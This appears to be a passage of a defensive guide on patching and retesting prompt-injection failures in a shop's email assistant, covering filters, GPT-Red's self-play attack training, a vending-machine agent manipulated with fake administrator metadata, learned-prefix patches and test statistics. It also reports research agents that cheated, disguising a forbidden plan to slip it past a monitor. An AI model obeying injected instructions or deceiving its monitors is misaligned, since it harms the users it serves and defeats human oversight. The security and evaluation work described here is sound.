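As in the scan that reported 14%, false alarms can outnumber real findings. The problem is usually worse for a filter, because attacks are much rarer among everyday messages than successful attacks are in a scan. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of normal messages, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. In a million messages, it would produce these results:

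| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked messages are attacks, or about 1%. In general, the share is

TPR × p ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of messages that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the same two rates as for an evaluator, here 99% and 1%. If a vendor tested the same filter on equal numbers of attacks and normal messages, 99% of its alarms would be correct. Both figures describe the same filter, but the shop will experience something much closer to the first.

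Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the share of blocked messages that are attacks, but reducing false alarms would raise it much more. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of normal messages, which is the total refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, about 17% of blocked messages would be attacks. For that share to reach half, the filter could wrongly block only about one normal message in 10,000.

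The shop can tolerate many false alarms if it holds suspicious emails for an employee to review instead of rejecting them. If it receives 200 emails a day, the original filter will wrongly hold about two of them, which the employee can sort out in a few minutes. A real attack will arrive once every 50 days on average. By then the employee will have released about a hundred harmless emails, and may release the attack as well.

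## Can the model itself be patched?

Code can limit the damage from the toaster email and a filter might catch it, but the most direct repair would be to change the weights so that the model ignores the hidden text.

### Why a weight change is not a local edit

During training, a program shows the model examples and changes each weight slightly to improve the results. The model uses largely the same weights to process every email, so the changes affect its other answers too.

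A toy model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it decides on refunds by computing

score = w₁ × h + w₂ × r

where h is 1 if an email contains hidden text and r is 1 if it asks for a refund (otherwise each is 0). The toy model pays when the score is above 1.5. A poisoned email has both features, and an honest complaint has only the second.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Poisoned email | Honest complaint |
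|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2 | 2 (pays) | 2 (pays) |
| After training on the poisoned email alone | −1 | 1 | 0 (refuses) | 1 (refuses) |
| After training on both emails | −2 | 2 | 0 (refuses) | 2 (pays) |

Training on the poisoned email alone lowers both weights, since both affect its score. The model stops paying the attacker, but it also stops paying honest customers. Adding the honest complaint to the training examples corrects this. However, some email programs insert invisible text for formatting, and an honest complaint from one of them would still score 0 because the training examples included nothing like it. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which of the billions of weights matter for which emails, so developers have to test for such side effects.

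### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This takes a large and varied supply of attacks, since a model trained on a small set may learn to resist only those. OpenAI's solution is GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections, which the company announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing with each other:

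1. The training program picks a task, a defender model to carry it out, and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outsider.
2. It also picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack for that place, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the draft. Eventually it submits a final version.
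4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. These earn no reward.
5. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to complete the task because a model rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to refuse everything. OpenAI used many defenders because, in early experiments with one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker trained alongside them than when its weights stayed fixed.

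OpenAI trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, with about as much computing as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. It then compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers, using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025 that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

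Some of this advantage comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could query the defender. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, because OpenAI didn't start using earlier versions of GPT-Red in training until later models. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

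GPT-Red also attacked a working agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used fake metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary code that verifies the sender could stop that trick without changing the model.

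### How much more robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The table shows how often different kinds of attack succeeded against the finished model.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's new indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
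| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The improvement is large. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning had succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1. But the lowest success rate for GPT-Red's own attacks, 0.05%, is for direct injections, and the shop's poisoned emails are indirect. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the model's versions. This appears to be the 3.77% rate for indirect attacks in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which is about 75 times the rate for direct ones. These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can send more than one email.

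The last row comes from a harder test. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some sets of tasks from training, including all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks. Mislabelled and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures, but the result suggests that resistance only partly carries over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks.

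OpenAI measured all these figures itself, and the same attacker, or closely related ones, supplied most of the attacks for both training and testing. Even attacks kept out of training may share features that GPT-5.6 has learned to recognise. The human attacks came from another source, but nobody adjusted them to get past GPT-5.6. New attacks developed by skilled outsiders against GPT-5.6 itself would be a more informative test.

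OpenAI has since reported even lower rates for GPT-6 Astra, released in September (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and the rate for direct ones was 0.01%. OpenAI again used the GPT-Red approach in training and GPT-Red's attacks in these tests. Its evidence on jailbreaks is better, because half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against separate attackers that adapted over several turns and weren't used in its training. OpenAI ran further injection tests with Gray Swan, but these aren't fully independent because OpenAI helped to run them.

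### A patch in front of the model

A company that can't wait for a new model might prefer a small add-on. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that leaves the original weights unchanged. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers. The researchers put 50 extra lists in front of the input and adjust their values through training. This learned prefix works a little like a system prompt, but its numbers needn't correspond to any words, so a developer can't read it to check what it does.

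Training a prefix requires a second, safer model to imitate, which can come from a different company. There are two stages. First, the safer model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix P to minimise

L(P) = −Σ log p(y | [P; x])

where x is a prompt, y is the safer model's answer, and [P; x] is the prefix followed by the prompt. The loss L falls as the patched model becomes more likely to give the safer answer. In the second stage, the researchers pair each safer answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt, and train the prefix to make the safer one relatively more likely. They keep only pairs in which one answer is clearly safer.

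Arif and colleagues tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests on several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the results for toxic language on prompts chosen to provoke it. The researchers also tried adding a plain instruction to generate safe responses. MMLU is a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | Toxic rate, unpatched | With the instruction | With the patch | MMLU, unpatched | MMLU, patched |
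|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The patches worked far better than the instruction. With them, the two Llama models lost almost nothing on MMLU, but Aya-23 lost 5.4 points. Its score on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%, although the patch had nothing to do with computer security.

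For Llama-2, the patch reduced toxicity by 69%. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices inside the model, reduced it by 73% but used about 200 times as many trainable parameters. LoRA also slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. Training took 1.7 hours for the patch and 2.3 for LoRA.

Arif and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on the patch for harmful requests. In one, an attacker model rewrote each request after seeing the target's response. All three attack methods succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones. The evidence is limited, because the rewriting attacker had only five queries per request, while Huang and colleagues' attacker eventually needed about eleven attempts per success. Arif and colleagues also used the same family of classifier, Llama Guard, to select training pairs and to judge the attacks, so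 a patch could have learned to satisfy the classifier. They say that whether the patch withstands stronger adaptive attacks remains an open question.

Combining patches is a bigger problem, because training a new one can weaken the old one. In a separate experiment on Llama-2, a patch for toxic language cut the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When the researchers trained the same patch further against gender bias, the rate rose to 58%, even though they had mixed in examples from the first round. In another experiment, they added a third round, against harmful requests, and the final toxic rate was 85%. Averaging separately trained patches failed almost completely. Software patches can conflict too, but programmers can usually add a new fix without undoing an old one.

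A safety score can also be misleading. A patch trained only against gender bias cut the toxic rate to zero, but the quality of the text fell sharply. Arif and colleagues therefore don't count this as an improvement in safety, although a developer who looked only at the toxic rate would have picked this patch.

### Agents that search for a fix

People designed both of these training methods, but researchers have also tried to automate the search for new ones. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment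 Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that existing tests measure.

Their system works on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents survey the research on the failure.
2. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in writing before they see any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
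4. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
5. A separate program scores the result on three to five safety benchmarks and checks whether the model has lost general ability.
6. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

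Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The system combines the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore gets zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. This favours methods that work on several versions of the failure.

Chen and colleagues tested fixes for ten failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures were jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal) and concealing uncertainty. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The fixes mostly still worked in conversations of up to five turns with Petri,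 a tool that puts models through adversarial scenarios, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In a separate test, the agents optimised for only one benchmark, and the improvement did not carry over to others. A provider that trains a model on one customer's poisoned email could easily have the same problem, because the model might learn to resist that type of wording but still obey the same instruction in another form.

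### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, and the researchers paid the humans $150 an hour.

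The agents learned from every attempt, but the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result for each failure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas. Even if all the methods were equally good and the scores varied by chance, the best of 150 would usually look better than the best of four. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and the experiment supports that conclusion.

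A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as their best came from a confirmed case, though they warn that more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

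They also ran an early test on a much larger model. Over about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. The agent had optimised for this audit, so the comparison probably overstates its success. The audit also did not cover failures outside the ten. Anthropic adds that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

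A search like this depends on having good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce results that look convincing but contain serious errors that people and agents both miss. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing failures with established benchmarks. No public benchmark covers whether a customer's toaster really arrived broken, so somebody would have to build a test before an agent could work on that problem.

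### What else changes in a new version

Fixing one failure can worsen another. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which can reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks but can also strengthen a model's existing bad tendencies. In the test on Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse or increased refusals of harmless requests.

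In the main experiments, the check for lost ability covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed this check only if the whole 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay below the original model's score. A method could therefore pass despite a small loss in these abilities, or a large loss in one that wasn't tested, such as writing polite replies to angry customers.

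OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's greater resistance to injections did not reduce its normal abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. It also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. The way OpenAI rewards defenders makes the first claim plausible. But training also changes in many other ways from one model to the next, so comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the adversarial training.

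Released versions can get worse in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update for ChatGPT, compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced. Sol made far fewer factual errors and resisted all the known injections in one test. But its share of acceptable answers fell from 97.0% to 91.4% on difficult prompts about sexual content, and from 82.7% to 76.5% on those about gore. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, although OpenAI saw no such increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. These figures show that a customer who wants one improvement may have to accept other changes with it. They aren't evidence that training against injections caused the declines, because OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

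### What a company that rents its model can do

The three methods need different kinds of access and take different amounts of time:

| Method | Who can use it | Time needed | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on GPT-Red's scale | A developer with the weights and very large computing resources | Usually until the next model release | None according to OpenAI, but outsiders can't isolate them |
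| Learned prefix | Someone who runs the model and has a safer one to imitate | 1.7 hours of training for Llama-2-7B | Lost knowledge in one model; later patches weaken earlier ones |
| Automated search for a method | Someone who can train the model and has several good tests of the failure | Up to 48 hours | No clear loss on three ability tests; other abilities unmeasured |

The shop rents its model through an API, which lets its code send text to the model and receive the answer. It can't change the weights. It also can't insert a learned prefix, because an ordinary API accepts text, not the lists of numbers that make up a prefix. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the shop could train a copy on poisoned and honest emails, but only with the methods the provider allows. Otherwise, it can report the attack to the provider and wait for a fix.

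The shop could also switch to an open model and run the automated search itself, since Anthropic has published the code. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960 in model calls, plus the graphics chips. Building the tests would be harder, because the shop would need several different sets of poisoned emails and enough honest ones to detect over-refusal. It would also lose any protection its current provider has trained into the rented model, and a small open model might handle ordinary complaints less well.

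If the shop stays with its provider, it should record the exact version of the model it uses. After the August update, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to one set of weights in ChatGPT and an older set in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so a test result for one might not hold for the other.

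## How can anyone tell that a fix has worked?

Suppose the shop's developer installs a filter against the email with the hidden refund instruction. She sends the email again, and this time the assistant ignores it. One failure proves little, because the attack may have worked only occasionally before. There are four ways to test the filter, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. Replay: she sends the original email again, many times.
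2. Rewording: she sends emails that make the same request in other words.
3. Unseen techniques: she sends attacks of kinds that nobody used when making the filter.
4. Adaptation: an attacker sees how the assistant responds and keeps revising the attack to get past the filter.

### Replaying and rewording the attack

A clean replay shows that the original text now fails, or at least rarely works. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times in fresh conversations and calculating a separate success rate for it. If the email's success rate falls from 20% to 2% after the filter is added, the attack works less often but still sometimes gets through.

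A replayed attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested simple defences on small stand-in applications. One defence, which only limited how much and how fast people could use the model, seemed to block 98% to 100% of attacks. This was because the test sent requests faster than the limit of five per second, so the application rejected nearly all of them. When the test sent requests more slowly, the same defence blocked none of the attacks.

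Maiorano also tested a filter with eight search patterns. In a first scan with six jailbreak prompts, the filter removed every finding. On a broader set of 20 prompts, it stopped only four. A language model then reworded each of the 20 in five ways, and the filter stopped 5 of the 100 versions. This was a small study by one author, and all the rewordings came from one model, but it shows that a filter can remove every finding from the original scan and still miss most attacks in a broader test. A refund limit in the payment software would not have this weakness, because it does not depend on how the email is worded.

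### Unseen techniques and adaptive attackers

A filter that blocks reworded attacks may still fail against a different technique. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an attack success rate can't show a weakness to, or a fix for, a technique that the test leaves out. In one study they cite, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after developers trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. They also cite Anthropic, which trained a model to recognise injections in tool results and found that early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted.

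To test for this, the shop's developer would have to leave entire attack techniques out of the filter's training examples. She might train the filter on emails with invisible text and test it on emails that claim false authority. If it caught those, that would suggest it detects something common to both kinds of attack.

Even then, the attacks do not adapt to the assistant's responses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Fixed transformations, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In an adaptive method called tree search, an attacker model generates several versions of a request and revises the most promising ones based on the responses. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8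 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5, usually within one or two rounds of revision.

Passing an adaptive test shows that the fix withstood an attacker with a particular level of skill, budget and knowledge of the target. This is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, but a better attacker might still succeed.

Among the tools described earlier, F5 AI Remediate, Giskard and promptfoo mainly automate the replay. Garak can reword its prompts and PyRIT can run an adaptive attack, but an operator has to set these features up. None of these tools' owners describes a default retest that holds back whole attack techniques or adapts to the fix, and the research system RvB comes closest to doing so.

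### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the attack still succeeds with probability p after the fix. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long run of failures is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 1%, and with 6,000 it is 0.05%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. No number of clean runs raises the lower bound above zero, so the test can't distinguish an attack that never works from one that works very rarely.

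Attackers can repeat their attempts too. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 0.05%, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6, the chance is 39% over 1,000 attempts. So even 6,000 test runs without a successful attack can't rule out a 39% chance of success for someone who sends the shop 1,000 emails.

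A short test often misses a rare failure. Kaur calculates that a system that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure. Comparing two versions takes even more attempts. A tester would need about 3,700 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix cut the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### When the attempts are related

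These bounds apply only to the kind of attack in the test. The developer's 300 clean runs might all use invisible text, while the next attacker uses visible text. Kaur notes that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another, unless something links the two. An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that the test left out.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. When garak sends 300 prompts ten times each, it makes 3,000 calls, but ten tries of one prompt are likely to give similar results. A standard correction estimates the effective number of attempts as

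n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tries per prompt and ρ measures how closely their results are related, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 calls are worth about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean scan rises from 0.10% to 0.19%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 300, and the bound is 1%. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but the bound always moves in this direction when results within a group are similar.

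The attacker's chances also depend on whether repeated attempts are independent. In hijacking tests published by NIST, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time and others almost never.

An average can hide this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models, which made their answers more random. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But more prompts had a small chance of success, so a larger share worked at least once in 49 tries.

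An adaptive attacker bases each message on the last reply, so the messages aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages. A failed campaign is stronger evidence that the fix worked if the same attacker often succeeds elsewhere. The shop's developer could check this by also running the attacker against the old assistant, without the filter.

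If an attacker breaks a vulnerable assistant in 90% of campaigns and an acceptably secure one in 10%, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against the secure assistant as against the vulnerable one. If the attacker breaks even the secure assistant in 85% of campaigns, failure is only one and a half times as likely, so a single failed campaign is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

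### Testing with honest customers

A filter that blocked every email would pass all four tests, so the developer also has to send ordinary emails before and after the fix. The numbers below are invented and assume 400 poisoned emails and 400 ordinary ones for each version.

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
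| Over-refusal: honest emails blocked | 4 of 400 (1%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Honest tasks completed correctly | 352 of 400 (88%) | 316 of 400 (79%) |
| Median delay per email | 6 seconds | 9 seconds |

The fix has an excellent result on attack success rate, but that rate doesn't measure its drawbacks. If the shop receives 200 emails a day, the filter will block about 16 more honest ones than before. The assistant also completes 36 fewer tasks in the test, and the extra blocking accounts for at most 32 of them. The others might fail because the filter lets an email through but removes the order number. The three-second delay hardly matters for email, though it might matter in a live chat.

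Public test sets can measure only part of this. Kaur mentions XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts for detecting over-refusal. Even if the assistant answered them all, the 95% upper bound on its over-refusal rate would be 1.2%, or more than two emails a day for the shop. XSTest also doesn't include customer complaints about kettles, so the developer would do better to collect several hundred real emails.

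Refusals can make a model look more resistant to attack than it is. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to 56% of the harmful requests and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the requests they answered, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Refusing a harmful request is usually right, so this isn't evidence of over-refusal. But the success rate alone can't show whether a model has become harder to manipulate or answers less often.

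### The same test on another day

If the developer repeats a test without changing anything, she may get a different result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices). An evaluator classed each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, although some of those changes were the evaluator's mistakes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time.

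Results can vary further when a language model writes the attacks. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) ran each experiment three times. The standard deviation of the attack success rate, which measures how much the results varied between runs, averaged 7.1 percentage points. For one set of attacks on Qwen3-8B, the mean success rate was 53.3% and the standard deviation was 11.5 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a fall from 53% to 45% in a test like this could easily be due to chance.

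The attacker may also take a different route each time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different paths in 100 attacks on the same vulnerable computer system. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a single prompt settled after about 20 to 50 samples. That may be enough to measure a common failure, but a prompt that fails 6% of the time could still produce 50 clean samples.

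Commercial scans have the same problem. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers of an automated testing tool reran a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. The tool's model makes many random decisions during a scan, and two runs diverge as soon as one decision differs. If a scan involves 200 decisions and each has at most a 99% chance of being repeated, two runs will match completely at most about 13% of the time. Lowering the temperature can't fully solve this, so the paper recommends leaving fewer decisions to the model, for instance by sorting files with fixed rules.

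### When the provider changes the model

A fix that passed every test may stop working when the provider updates the model. The available Gemini versions changed twice while researchers were designing the persuasion test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). In that case the model became safer, and the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted to persuade people on some extreme topics about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

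Other updates have had less favourable results. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found improvements and declines across seven kinds of task. It also cites a later study in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make them more resistant to attack.

Upgrading to a newer model carries a similar risk. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer models broke their rules less often in five families and more often in four. The researchers stress only the increases for Grok and GPT, since several of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

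In Franco's study, two kinds of jailbreak that all three models faced succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Requests reworded once with a persuasive argument succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Over the same update, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The tests of Fable 5.1 used a different attacker model, so Franco claims only that resistance declined overall, not by how much.

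The shop's developer can prepare by saving every attack that has worked and replaying the collection whenever the model changes. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) similarly replayed attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models on the others to see which weaknesses persisted, and also ran a new search for attacks against each generation. The shop needs both replays and new searches, because old attacks can't reveal a weakness that arrived with the update. Franco's results suggest that well-known tricks eventually stop working on leading models, so every attack in a months-old collection could fail even if the new version were easier to attack in other ways.

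### Pass marks in continuous testing

Software teams often run tests automatically after every change and block the release if one fails. An ordinary test either passes or fails, but an attack success rate is a number, so the team has to set a limit for it. The team can base the limit on the harm it is willing to accept. It can also test the current version several times and set the limit just above the normal variation in the results, which catches new problems but accepts all the existing ones.

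Suppose the shop sends 300 independent attacks after each change and passes the assistant if at most six, or 2%, succeed. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 3% will still pass about 20% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.5% will fail about 17% of the time. Developers sometimes rerun a failed test, hoping the failure was a fluke. With three tries, the assistant with the 3% rate has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The shop should therefore set the number of runs in advance and count them all.

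A pass mark also doesn't show which attacks succeeded. If the 300 attempts are 30 emails sent ten times each, the six successes could come from six emails that worked once each or from a single email that worked six times out of ten. Both results pass, but in the second case, an attacker who found that email and sent it three times would have about a 94% chance of getting the refund.

The developer could instead set a limit for each attack and each kind of harm. She might block a release after one wrongful refund but allow a few harmless lapses in tone. She also needs a maximum for over-refusals and a minimum for completed tasks. Otherwise, a change that blocks more honest customers could pass with a better score than the version it replaces.

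## Should failures of language models be handled as software bugs?

Once the shop's staff page encodes its summaries, the hostile snippet doesn't run at all, and the developer can mark the bug as fixed. A pass mark that lets 2% of attacks succeed would make no sense for that bug. For the hidden refund instruction, she can at best show that it now works less often. Security specialists disagree about whether such a failure belongs in the system that the software industry uses for bugs.

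### What bug handling depends on

Bug handling works well when a failure breaks a specification, other people can reproduce it, someone can locate the cause, and a patch removes it. The failure also needs an identifier and a severity score, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw and how urgent it is, and an owner who can ship the fix. The shop's three failures compare as follows:

| | Unsafe staff page | Missing refund limit | Obeyed hidden instruction |
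|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Customers' text must appear as text | Clear once the managers choose a limit | Depends on who may ask for what |
| Reproducible failure | Every time | Every time, if the test calls the refund tool directly | In a share of runs |
| Locatable cause | One line of code | One missing check | All the weights acting on all the text |
| Patch that closes the hole | Output encoding | A check in the payment software | None known; training and filters lower the rate |
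| Identifier and severity score | Routine in a product that others use | Possible in a product that others use | Possible, but severity depends on the assistant's tools |
| Owner who can ship the fix | The shop | The shop | The shop for permissions, the provider for weights |

The hidden instruction partly meets some of these conditions. Everyone at the shop would agree that a customer shouldn't get a refund on a stranger's order, and the developer can reproduce the failure in some fraction of attempts. But if the email works only 5% of the time, a reviewer at the model's provider who tries it five times may well see no failure and close her report, so she should state how many attempts she made and how many succeeded.

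Ownership of a vulnerability is harder to settle, because the provider can retrain the model but doesn't know the shop's refund rules. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, lists ownership among the unresolved problems and argues that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". That claim seems too strong, because some AI flaws already go through those processes.

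### What can get a CVE number

Organisations called numbering authorities, often the makers of the affected products, assign CVE numbers. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules add a second part to the narrow definition of a vulnerability that NIST quotes. This part covers any behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one, which seems to include an assistant obeying a stranger's hidden instruction. An authority may not refuse a number solely because a product uses AI, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists.

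Other rules exclude much of what a scanner finds. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability, so an attacker who rewords an email to evade the shop's guardrail hasn't found a new vulnerability. Behaviour without a security impact shouldn't count either, which probably excludes a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write something offensive, since the attacker gains no access to anything. Flaws in products that were never publicly available shouldn't be numbered, so the shop's home-made staff page wouldn't get a number, despite its textbook flaw.

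The rules also limit how many numbers one weakness can receive. Two vulnerabilities should get separate numbers if someone can fix each without fixing the other, and an authority that is unsure should assign only one. If all 132 of AutoPI's sub-techniques worked on an assistant and nobody could fix them separately, they would share a number.

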